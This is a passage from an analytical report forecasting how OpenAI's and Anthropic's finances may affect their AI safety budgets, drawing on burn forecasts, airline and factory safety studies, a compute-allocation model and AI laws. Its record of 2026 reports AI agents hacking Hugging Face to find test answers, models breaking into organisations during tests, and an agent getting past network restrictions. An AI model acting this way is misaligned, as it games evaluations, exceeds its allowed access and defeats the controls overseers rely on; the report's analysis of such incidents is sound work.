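So the date depends on 2027 going as planned, which requires revenue to triple. If revenue came in 10% short and spending stayed the same, the burn would rise by $10.5 billion, or 26%. Burn is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest percentage error in either produces a large one in burn. OpenAI's revenue run rate was flat in the autumn, but outside data suggest that it won back some market share from Anthropic after cutting prices, according to Inc. Russia. The price cuts may not raise revenue much, because each new customer pays less.

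### Anthropic's errors ran the other way

The Decoder reported in early 2026 that Anthropic aimed to break even as early as 2028. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, followed by a small operating loss in the third. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, before spending on equipment, according to ynet. Anthropic is not yet consistently profitable, but it is well ahead of its plan.

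Its short-range forecast was also low, though by much less. Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, as Prof G Markets' *Inside OpenAI's leaked financials* (2026) reports from the Wall Street Journal, and it took in $11.6 billion, or 6% more. The quarter was well under way when the forecast appeared, so this was an easy test. (Prof G Markets describes the forecast as growth of 130% on the year before. The figure only fits growth on the quarter before.)

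Both companies underestimated demand, but the extra demand drained OpenAI's cash and added to Anthropic's. Many of OpenAI's extra users pay nothing, and it had to rent capacity in a hurry to serve them. Anthropic charges mostly by use and keeps around 80 cents of each dollar after serving costs, so unexpected customers brought in cash. A projection that tests demand 20% higher than expected therefore needs a different cash effect for each company. A simulator like TS Imagine's, which links higher revenue to higher burn, suits the OpenAI of 2025 but would wrongly show Anthropic burning more cash as its revenue rises.

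Underestimating demand still cost Anthropic something, because it had to rent short-term capacity at high prices in the third quarter.

### Forecasts that share the same sources

Other published numbers that seem to support these forecasts independently often come from the same source. TS Imagine quotes Deutsche Bank's estimate that OpenAI would lose about $140 billion from 2024 to 2029. By The Decoder's figures, OpenAI's own autumn 2025 projection was $118 billion of cash burn over those years. Its early 2026 projection was $228 billion, so Deutsche Bank's estimate looked pessimistic beside the first projection but optimistic beside the one a few months later.

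Outsiders have had little to work with besides leaked figures. The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* quotes an investor complaining that in fundraising talks "you are not even allowed to ask" how much cash OpenAI is burning. Mallaby used leaked projections, and TS Imagine used Deutsche Bank, HSBC and leaked accounts. Three forecasts based on the same leak are worth little more than one, and all three go out of date when the company revises its plan.

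Market prices reflect more people's judgement, but they have moved just as much. In late November 2025, insurance on Oracle's debt cost 104 basis points a year, according to Fortune (2025). It now costs 385. Assuming a 60% loss in default, the implied chance of default rose from 1.7% to 6.4% a year. The earlier calculation for OpenAI assumed that Oracle had a 2% yearly chance of defaulting for reasons of its own. Applied to the 2025 price, that calculation would have put the risk from OpenAI at zero. The price rose because the news changed, and a forecaster still relying on the 2025 answer would be badly wrong today.

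None of these forecasts estimates what would happen to safety spending. TS Imagine comes closest, remarking in passing that cloud credits can't pay safety researchers. It guesses that about 60% of Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI came as credits for Microsoft's own cloud, but says the real split isn't public. The remark is useful even if that figure is wrong, because a developer with plenty of credits and little cash might keep its compute for safety experiments but lose its safety staff.

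Financial forecasts are also a poor guide to safety budgets because their errors are so large. OpenAI overshot its 2026 burn forecast by $20 billion. Anthropic's estimated safety spending, at the rate of the first half of the year, is about $1 billion a year. A safety budget of that size could double or disappear without a noticeable change in the company-wide forecast.

### Correcting a new forecast for old errors

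The record of published forecasts is short, but a forecaster can use it to adjust OpenAI's expected cash burn of $40 billion for 2027. The simplest way is to compare how far off earlier forecasts were by how many years ahead they were made.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Forecast burn ($ billion) | Latest figure ($ billion) | Latest ÷ forecast | Same error applied to 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
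| Early 2025, for 2025 | 7 | 8 | 1.1 | 46 |
| Early 2026, for 2026 | 25 | 45 | 1.8 | 72 |
| Autumn 2025, for 2026 | 17 | 45 | 2.6 | 106 |
| Early 2025, for 2026 | 8 | 45 | 5.6 | 225 |

The December forecast for 2027 falls chronologically between the second and third rows. If OpenAI starts the year with $90 billion, a cash burn of $72 billion would leave it with $18 billion, and a burn of $106 billion would exhaust its cash in about ten months. With the company's own figure for cash burn, it would end the year with $50 billion.

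Correcting spending and revenue separately gives an estimate inside that range. In 2026, spending came out 45% above the early forecast and revenue 17% above it. If the 2027 forecasts are too low by the same percentages, spending would be $211 billion, revenue $122 billion and the burn about $88 billion, which would use up nearly all the cash.

OpenAI's past errors suggest that its burn in 2027 is more likely to be above $40 billion than below it, and that the forecast range should reach at least $90 billion. A range of $35 billion to $45 billion around the company's own forecast would have missed the 2026 result by a wide margin. However, $88 billion should not be the new central estimate, because the table covers only two years at one company, the three errors for 2026 measure the same surprise from different dates, and OpenAI may have learned from it. For Anthropic, the correction should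 be smaller and probably in the opposite direction, although its growth has slowed and its large compute bills are not yet due.

The same adjustment would not have corrected Mallaby's forecast, because his mistake was about funding. Someone who had doubled OpenAI's forecast burn in January 2026 but shared Mallaby's view of investors would have been more confident that the company was about to fail, and would still have been wrong. Forecasts of burn and funding need separate corrections, though their errors are probably linked. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and then spent $25 billion more than it had planned. A shortage of capacity explains some of the extra spending, but a company with plenty of cash also has less reason to economize. If the round had failed, OpenAI would presumably have trained fewer or smaller models. It had planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about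 $65 billion in 2027, and managers can postpone some of that.

A simulation can reflect this by letting spending rise after a successful funding round and fall after a failed one. This lowers the simulated chance of running out of cash, because a developer without investors cuts its plans before the money is gone. It also raises the chance of needing new capital, because a developer that has just raised money spends it sooner.

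Published warnings are hard to score because a company may change its plans in response. If HSBC's estimate of a $207 billion funding gap had persuaded OpenAI to give up a quarter of its data-centre leases, the gap would never have appeared. The estimate would then look like a false alarm, even though it had been right about the original plan. A forecaster can avoid this by publishing the cash a company will need if it keeps to its plans, along with a separate probability that it cuts them by, for example, a fifth. HSBC published the cash figure and recommended the cut, but the coverage of its estimate gives no probability that OpenAI would make it.

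## What firms in other industries do with safety when money is short

The formula also depends on how likely a developer is to cut safety work when it runs short of cash, and frontier developers' records are too short to estimate this from. Economists have studied the same question in airlines, factories and mines. Most of their studies find that safety gets modestly worse when money is tight, though the effect may vanish at the largest companies. The economists could seldom see safety budgets, so they mostly counted accidents and injuries.

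### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of a crash couldn't lower the profit used to explain it. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and year-to-year changes in conditions.

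In Rose's data, airlines with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Because accidents are so rare, the 95% range around this estimate runs from about 15% fewer to slightly more. Good managers might improve both profit and safety, which would link the two even if money made no difference. Rose tested this by comparing each airline only with itself over time, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise.

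The effect came mostly from the smaller airlines. Among the 15 smallest, the same fall in margin was associated with roughly 16% to 21% more accidents. Among the six largest, profit had no clear effect. The accident data were too limited to prove that the groups differed, but the groups clearly differed in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while the large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Careful airlines may report more of what goes wrong, so Rose trusts the accident data more.

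### Factories short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points of its assets), injuries in its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. Injuries rose after the debt did, not before, so the injuries probably didn't cause the debt. But a company's cash flow and cash in hand made no measurable difference once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

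A company may borrow more for reasons that also make its work more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three outside events that changed how much cash companies had, and compared affected workplaces with similar ones that each event barely affected.

| Event | Affected companies | Effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on foreign profits brought home, 2004 | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries with more cash | Effect is no longer statistically significant in the basic model when workplaces are matched within industries |
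| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more injuries with less cash | The two groups were already on different trends |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers, in their other businesses | 8.4% fewer injuries with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies |

Cohn and Wardlaw extrapolated these percentages from smaller changes. The tax cut and the credit freeze changed cash flow by less than a third of a standard deviation, and injuries by 2.4% and 2.8%. Scaling these changes up to a full standard deviation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the shock. A full standard deviation is 14.6% of a company's assets. For a company with $140 billion of assets, that is about $20 billion a year, or as much as OpenAI overshot its 2026 burn forecast.

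Products also become less safe. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Two of the paper's tests used cash shocks that hit whole industries from outside, which makes it less likely that a few badly run companies explain the result. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because companies can delay them.

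### Distress, bankruptcy and lenders

These studies compare companies with more and less money, few of which were about to fail. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013), Phillips and Sertsios looked at airlines in financial distress and in bankruptcy, using lost baggage and late arrivals as measures of quality. These aren't safety measures, but cutting spending on quality, like cutting spending on safety, can save an airline cash now and reduce its revenue later. Quality fell when airlines were in distress and recovered somewhat in bankruptcy.

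A likely reason is that court protection from creditors leaves the airline with cash to spend on its customers. A developer under court protection may therefore be no more likely to cut safety work than one still struggling to avoid bankruptcy, so P(cut | out) may not be the highest of the three probabilities. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a liquidation.

Lenders can put pressure on a firm long before it goes bankrupt. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, such as a minimum level of profit relative to interest. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand repayment or insist on changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that lenders' pressure to cut costs after such breaches made workplaces less safe for ordinary employees. OpenAI plans to borrow, so a forecaster should check what its loan contracts require as well as how much cash they provide.

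### Studies that find no effect, or the opposite

Several earlier studies of American airlines found little connection between finances and accidents. Rose thinks the studies covered too few accidents to detect one. When she split her own data into ten-year periods, her results became inconclusive too.

Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that violations are different from injuries, since a company may save money in ways that inspectors don't penalize. If they are right, companies short of money protect the safety work that outsiders check and cut the rest. An AI developer might keep publishing test results for each new model while cutting research that outsiders don't see.

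Nuclear power is the best-known case of safety improving under commercial pressure. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't and found that safety improved. She measured safety by counting emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions. These events are rare, so the estimates are noisy, according to a London School of Economics blog (LSE 2014).

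Lei and Tsai (2019) challenged this kind of result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After they corrected problems with the data and methods, the effect on emergency shutdowns was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that the sales did no measurable harm. The sales are also evidence about the profit motive, not about a shortage of money. A reactor earns nothing during an emergency shutdown, so an owner that depends on selling electricity has a commercial reason to prevent one. Some AI safety work has a similar payoff, such as stopping a model from deleting a customer's files, but work on dangers that no customer has met yet does not.

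Airlines may also be safest when their profits are far from their targets. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, he found that an airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% its results were above or below its profit target. Rose assumed that risk rises steadily as profit falls, so the two studies disagree about airlines in deep financial trouble. Madsen's result suggests that the temptation to save money on safety is strongest when a small saving would be enough to reach the target. He doubted that managers consciously trade safety for profit.

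Caskey and Ozel found more workplace injuries at companies that met or only just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, which they attribute to less pressure for short-term results. Anthropic now reports to analysts every quarter and OpenAI plans to go public next year, so both could face this pressure even with plenty of cash.

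The study that fits AI developers best is about metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines how safety changed with short-term swings in world metal prices, which a single mine can't control. Injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when prices rose, but injuries fell when a mine got more cash without its ore becoming more valuable.

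Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain the result in a later version of the paper. A higher price for its output gives a mine more money for safety, but it also raises the revenue lost for every hour spent on safety instead of digging. In their data, the lost output usually mattered more than the extra money. Safety can therefore suffer when prices are high as well as when money is short, and a developer with more demand than its chips can serve is in much the same position as a mine when prices are high.

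### Why a shortage of money can reduce safety

One reason is that safety spending pays off late. Suppose a project costs $10 million now and prevents $16 million of losses four years later. If a company borrows at 9% a year, as Anthropic would on its Broadcom notes, the saving is worth $11.3 million today, so the project is worth doing. At 13%, the rate if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, the saving is worth only $9.8 million, less than the project costs, so the company would drop it.

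Serious accidents are rare, so managers also can't easily show investors what safety spending achieved. Cohn and Wardlaw report that companies generally don't track what they spend on workplace safety. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in injuries is associated with a 6.1% fall in company value. If the injuries cause that fall, some cuts to safety spending cost shareholders more than they save. But badly run companies may simply have both more injuries and lower values.

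Much of the harm from AI also falls on people other than the developer. An injured worker can sue or ask for higher pay, and an airline passenger can choose another airline, but someone harmed by a stranger's misuse of an AI model may have no dealings with the developer. This gives the developer too little reason to spend on safety in good years as well as bad ones, so it affects P(cut | enough) as much as P(cut | dependent).

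A company that is liable for all the harm it causes still can't pay more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of harm, and spending $1 billion a year on safety work would cut its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The work would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. A company worth $1 trillion would have to pay for all of that harm, so the work is worth its cost. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so the work saves it only $0.5 billion a year on average, and it has no financial reason to continue. In this example, the work costs the company more than it saves once the company's value falls below $200 billion.

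The problem therefore depends much more on what a company is worth than on how much cash it has. At a quarter of the $1.25 trillion valuation it sought in October, OpenAI would still be worth about $310 billion, which is above the line. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues that fits this reasoning. It found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets.

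A company close to failure also has a reason to gamble. If it releases a model before it finishes testing, it might win enough customers to save itself. If the release goes badly, the owners lose shares that were already nearly worthless.

The cost of rebuilding a specialist team discourages cuts. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, and finding and training a replacement costs $800,000, dismissing the researcher saves money only if funds stay short for more than about ten months. The economists James Brown and Bruce Petersen found in 2011 that companies likely to have trouble raising money used their cash reserves to keep research spending steady. But they studied total research spending, which a developer could keep steady while moving people from safety to product work.

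### What carries over to AI developers

By revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the largest airlines in Rose's study, where profit made no clear difference to safety. She suggests that the aviation regulator may have watched those airlines more closely, that they may have found it easier to raise money, and that they flew enough for outsiders to judge their real risk. Anthropic has the money, but OpenAI has struggled to complete a funding round. Neither has a regulator that inspects it the way airlines are inspected, or a long record of accidents per million uses. OpenAI is therefore more like the smaller airlines than its size suggests.

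The swings in developers' finances are also much larger than those in the studies. Anthropic's operating margin fell by about 12 percentage points between the second and third quarters of 2026, more than a standard deviation for Rose's airlines. OpenAI's operating loss is bigger than its revenue. Multiplying Rose's 7.4% by swings of this size would extrapolate far beyond the airline data.

Airline accidents are hard to hide, and insurers, passengers and pilots all have reasons to punish a careless airline. An AI developer that cuts safety research may have no accident as a result, or none that anyone can trace to the cut, which makes it easier to cut quietly. A lack of reported AI incidents is also weak evidence that safety work is continuing, because a smaller team may find fewer problems.

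Airlines, factories and mines also had to meet minimum safety rules, so the studies measure only the changes companies made despite those rules. A developer with fewer binding rules has more room to cut, which suggests that a shortage of money would affect its safety work more.

AI developers differ from firms in other industries mainly because their safety work relies on compute, which makes up about 70% of Anthropic's estimated safety spending. Factory safety depends on maintenance, training and equipment, which take months to run down or rebuild. An AI developer can move chips from safety experiments to customers in a day and move them back just as quickly. Because rehiring is expensive, developers have a reason to keep safety staff that doesn't apply to compute. Whether staff or compute is at risk therefore depends on customer demand as well as on money.

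| | Strong demand, too few chips | Weak demand, idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of money | Safety compute at risk | Little pressure to cut |
| Money tight | Compute and staff both at risk | Staff at risk, compute mostly safe |

This table is inferred from the mining and factory studies, which include no AI companies. It suggests that P(cut | dependent) should differ between a developer whose investors lose interest while customers are waiting to buy and one whose customers are leaving.

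### From injury rates to the chance of a cut

The formula uses the chance that safety spending falls past some threshold, but the studies report average changes in harm. Getting that chance from the studies takes two assumptions. The first is that a 10% rise in injuries reflects a 10% fall in safety spending, which is a guess. If spending less on safety did only half as much damage, the same rise in injuries would imply a 20% fall in spending. The second is how much safety spending normally varies. Suppose its yearly change follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the threshold is a 25% fall.

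| Average effect of the squeeze on safety spending | Chance of a fall of 25% or more |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 5% lower | 16% |
| 10% lower | 23% |
| 20% lower | 40% |

A modest drop in average spending can double the chance of a large cut because it moves many more developers past the threshold. The multiplier is smaller when the chance is already high. If a developer had a 50% chance of a cut, a squeeze that lowered average spending by 10% would raise that chance to 69%, about 1.4 times as high.

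When the chance of a cut is low to begin with, a cautious estimate is that a shortage of money multiplies it by between 1 (no effect) and 2, with 1.5 as a starting point. This rests mainly on Cohn and Wardlaw's results for three cash shocks, which cover many industries and all point the same way. Their 8% to 12% would put the factor at about 2 or slightly more. It should be lower because they scaled up much smaller observed changes, Rose found no clear effect at large airlines, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

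The upper half of the range suits a developer that is short of both money and chips, or one whose lenders can demand savings. The lower half suits a developer with idle chips, especially if the forecast is about safety's share of compute. In that case the true factor could be below 1, because the developer is being compared with a richer one that needs every chip for its customers. None of these studies gives a usable number for P(cut | out). A reasonable default is to set it equal to P(cut | dependent) for a developer that keeps operating under court protection, and much higher for one that is closing down.

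## What AI developers have done with safety budgets, and what could hold them up

Since 2023, frontier developers have gone back on safety commitments under competitive pressure and have slowed their own work after incidents. This short record can be compared with those of airlines and mines, but none of the developers was running out of cash, and investors were willing to fund them in every case.

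### The record since 2023

| Event | Finances at the time | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reportedly withholds promised compute from a safety team, 2023–24 | Losing money, but investors were eager | Other uses for the chips |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | $8 billion operating loss in 2025, revenue more than doubling in a quarter | Rival developers |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model, August–September 2026 | More than $100 billion in cash, burning about $11 billion a quarter | Attacks by its own agents |
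| Anthropic pauses some training and testing, August 2026 | About $132 billion in cash, small operating loss | Break-ins by its own models |

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Unnamed sources told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its compute.

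The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI's compute had since grown tenfold, keeping the promise in full would have taken 2% of the new total.

A shortage of money is a poor explanation for what happened. OpenAI depended on new capital, but Microsoft had reportedly committed $10 billion in January 2023, and investors put in another $6.6 billion in October 2024. Competition for chips and a struggle over who ran the company are better explanations. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that the board took him back. The directors most concerned about safety then lost their seats, six months before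 the team closed.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 concerned when it would pause development rather than how much it would spend on safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it needs before it develops more capable models, had committed it to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Money probably didn't force the change. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), but it went on to raise $65 billion in May. Nobody outside the company can tell whether safety spending changed too, because Anthropic didn't publish the share of its compute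 used for safety until September.

Anthropic still holds this position. thezvi reads its prospectus as a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. Wang and Soni (2026) point out in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company released a new Opus model in September, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay.

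The pauses of 2026 followed a series of attacks by AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic stopped some of its own for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions, and the company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved a model that had done badly in safety tests and was due for release in October.

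OpenAI did this while asking investors for $30 billion, so a developer that needs capital can still make an expensive decision for safety. But a pause doesn't necessarily increase a safety budget. Some of the attacks had happened during safety tests, so the companies stopped some of their testing along with their training. Anthropic, for example, halted its external cybersecurity evaluations. A forecaster who counted safety compute during those weeks might have recorded a cut.

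Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers, nearly 3% of its workforce, to security, reliability and privacy. Only the security work clearly counts as safety spending as defined here, since Anthropic would want a reliable service even if its models were harmless. The engineers would add 17% to the guess of 300 safety staff if a third of them went to security, and 50% if all of them did.

These cases suggest that P(cut | enough) is well above zero. Five developers over three and a half years is about 17 developer-years. Even if superalignment were the only cut in that time, the rate would be about 6% per developer per year, and outsiders would have missed most of the quieter cuts. These cases provide little evidence about how much a shortage of money adds to that rate, and none about P(cut | out).

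### Three uses for the same chips

A developer can get more compute for safety by taking it from paying customers or from capability research. Suppose Anthropic had moved 10% of its total compute from paying customers to safety in the first half of 2026. The accounting cost would have been $0.9 billion, but paying customers used only about 27% of the compute, so they would have lost more than a third of their capacity, and Anthropic could have lost about $6 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue. Taking the compute from capability research would have cost no revenue at first, but it would have delayed the next model, and Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue.

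In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how one developer should divide its compute during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the developer's compute doubles every six months. Capability research gets 50% of the compute, customers 45% and safety 5%.

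The model has three moving parts:

- The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Halving its share cuts its speed to 71%. The takeoff period then lasts about four months longer, since growing compute makes up some of the lost time.
- Safety research builds up knowledge. Compared with full speed, its pace is ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%). Half of the learning therefore needs no dedicated compute, and doubling the safety share speeds learning up by only a fifth.
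- The danger at any moment is (danger of operating at the current capability + danger of each step up) × e^(−safety knowledge). Adding this up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, which makes the probability 75%.

In the model, a regulator chooses the compute split that makes catastrophe least likely, but it can't delay any capability by more than 12 months or reduce the value of service to customers by more than a fixed amount. In Gan's main case, the limit on lost service is 11.5% of the value customers would have received during the takeoff period. The value of service also scales with the square root of the compute used to serve customers, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces that value by 1 − √(35.2/45), or 11.5%. The safety share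 rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

Changing the timing lowers it to 51% without customers losing any more. The best schedule Gan found starts by devoting more than a third of all compute to safety, then lowers the share in steps back to 5% by halfway up the capability scale. Knowledge gained early protects against all later danger. Customers also lose less early on, when the models are weaker and there is less compute to give up.

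An outsider watching a developer follow this schedule would see its safety share fall from over a third to 5% within months and might report that the developer had abandoned safety. A forecast question about the share should therefore exempt a decline the developer announced in advance, or use an average over the whole period.

### Who should give up the compute

Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces the hazard by 25% more than moving it from customers. Both moves add the same safety compute, but slowing research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. However, it also delays the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its chips and they could go to customers. How much this delay matters depends on how many of those chips customers can use.

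| Share of compute customers can use afterwards | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking compute from customers costs the same as taking it from research when customers can use 63.5% of the compute. That share rises if the regulator asks for a bigger sacrifice, because each further chip matters more to customers who have already lost many. Once customers give up more than about 30% of the value of their service, taking compute from research is always cheaper.

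Research is also always the cheaper place to cut if it starts with more than 64% of compute, because each point removed then slows it less. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, which suggests the compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and safety work. Subtracting the most that free access could have cost ($0.64 billion) and the estimate for safety compute ($0.36 billion) leaves 62%, just below the 64% threshold, so Anthropic's accounts don't settle whether research is the cheaper place to cut.

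### What Gan assumes

The fall from 75% to 51% follows from a set of assumptions and is not an estimate of real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The assumed effect of safety research is based on a single judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Gan also assumes the 50/5/45 split and that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

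Who should pay also depends on the model's assumptions. If extra service loses its value to customers faster than a square root implies, the break-even point can rise to 240%, and research should always pay. If it loses value more slowly, the point can fall to 43%, and customers should pay in both rows of the table. Customers should also pay in both rows if safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes.

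The model's biggest limitation for a forecaster is that its developer has no interests of its own. The developer does what the regulator decides, and the model represents rivals only as a deadline. The model can therefore indicate where safety compute should come from, but not whether a real developer would provide any.

Gan's work is more directly useful on spending floors, which a regulator might hesitate to set before anyone knows how well safety research works. In ten versions of the model in which safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, a share fixed in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best fixed share chosen with full knowledge. When safety work does speed up capability, the share fixed in advance can be about 6 points worse. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a floor of this kind, with at least a third of AI research budgets going to safety and ethical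 use. Anthropic's July figure was 6% of research compute.

### What caution costs, and what incidents cost

Safety measures can cost a developer far more in lost revenue than it spends on safety. Suppose Anthropic's revenue grows along the middle path projected earlier, to $122 billion in the year to September 2027, and safety measures delay all of that growth by a month. The company would earn an extra month of revenue at today's level, about $5.7 billion, but lose the final month's revenue, about $12.9 billion. The delay would cost about $7 billion, roughly seven times Anthropic's estimated yearly safety spending. If only half of the growth depends on new models, the cost would be about $3.6 billion.

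OpenAI's flat run rate this autumn is consistent with this, since the company shelved its new model at the end of September. But OpenAI had also cut prices, so the lack of a new model probably explains only part of why the run rate was flat.

Incidents can also be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may have to withdraw, retrain or modify models already in use "at significant expense". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Careful developers could be harmed by a careless one's mistake, which weakens each company's reason to be careful.

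So far, customers have hardly reacted to safety incidents. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and so did Anthropic's, despite its own break-ins. The incidents may have mattered more to OpenAI's funding. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman signalled in September that the company wouldn't go ahead with its stock market listing while safety risks were mounting. OpenAI needs the capital from a listing, so an incident that delays it makes the company more likely to run short of money.

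If a serious incident halved Anthropic's revenue for six months, the company would lose about $17 billion at the third-quarter level. By a rough calculation, a one-month delay that costs $7 billion would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the incident by at least about 40 percentage points. If the incident also wiped $100 billion off the company's market value, a reduction of about 6 points would be enough. Managers who think mainly about this year's revenue will therefore delay much less often than managers who think about what the company is worth.

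Refusing business for ethical reasons can also put revenue at risk. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The dispute's effect isn't obvious in its accounts, since revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter.

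### What the laws compel

Wang and Soni report that Anthropic expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI. If it doesn't, a law might keep safety work going.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the strongest duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce risks to society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2026 revenue would be about $1.6 billion, more than its estimated safety spending for the year. But the Act doesn't require a minimum safety budget, so a developer that finds a cheaper way to meet the duties can spend less.

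California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of Anthropic's yearly safety spending. Developers write their own frameworks and can weaken them as long as they publish the change and their reasons, much as Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February.

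New York's law is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI. A forecaster can check whether any state law sets an amount of money, compute or staff for safety work, or only requires plans and reports.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it could make cuts to safety budgets easier to see if the auditors examine safety resources and publish their findings.

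Suppose that testing, security and incident reporting, the work these laws cover, make up 40% of a developer's safety spending. The developer could then cut the other 60%, including all of its long-term alignment research, without breaking the law. These laws therefore only slightly lower the probability of a 25% fall in safety spending. They matter much more for forecasting whether a developer will stop testing its models altogether.

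### Who controls the board

Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual ownership rules that give people other than investors power over the board, and boards can protect budgets.

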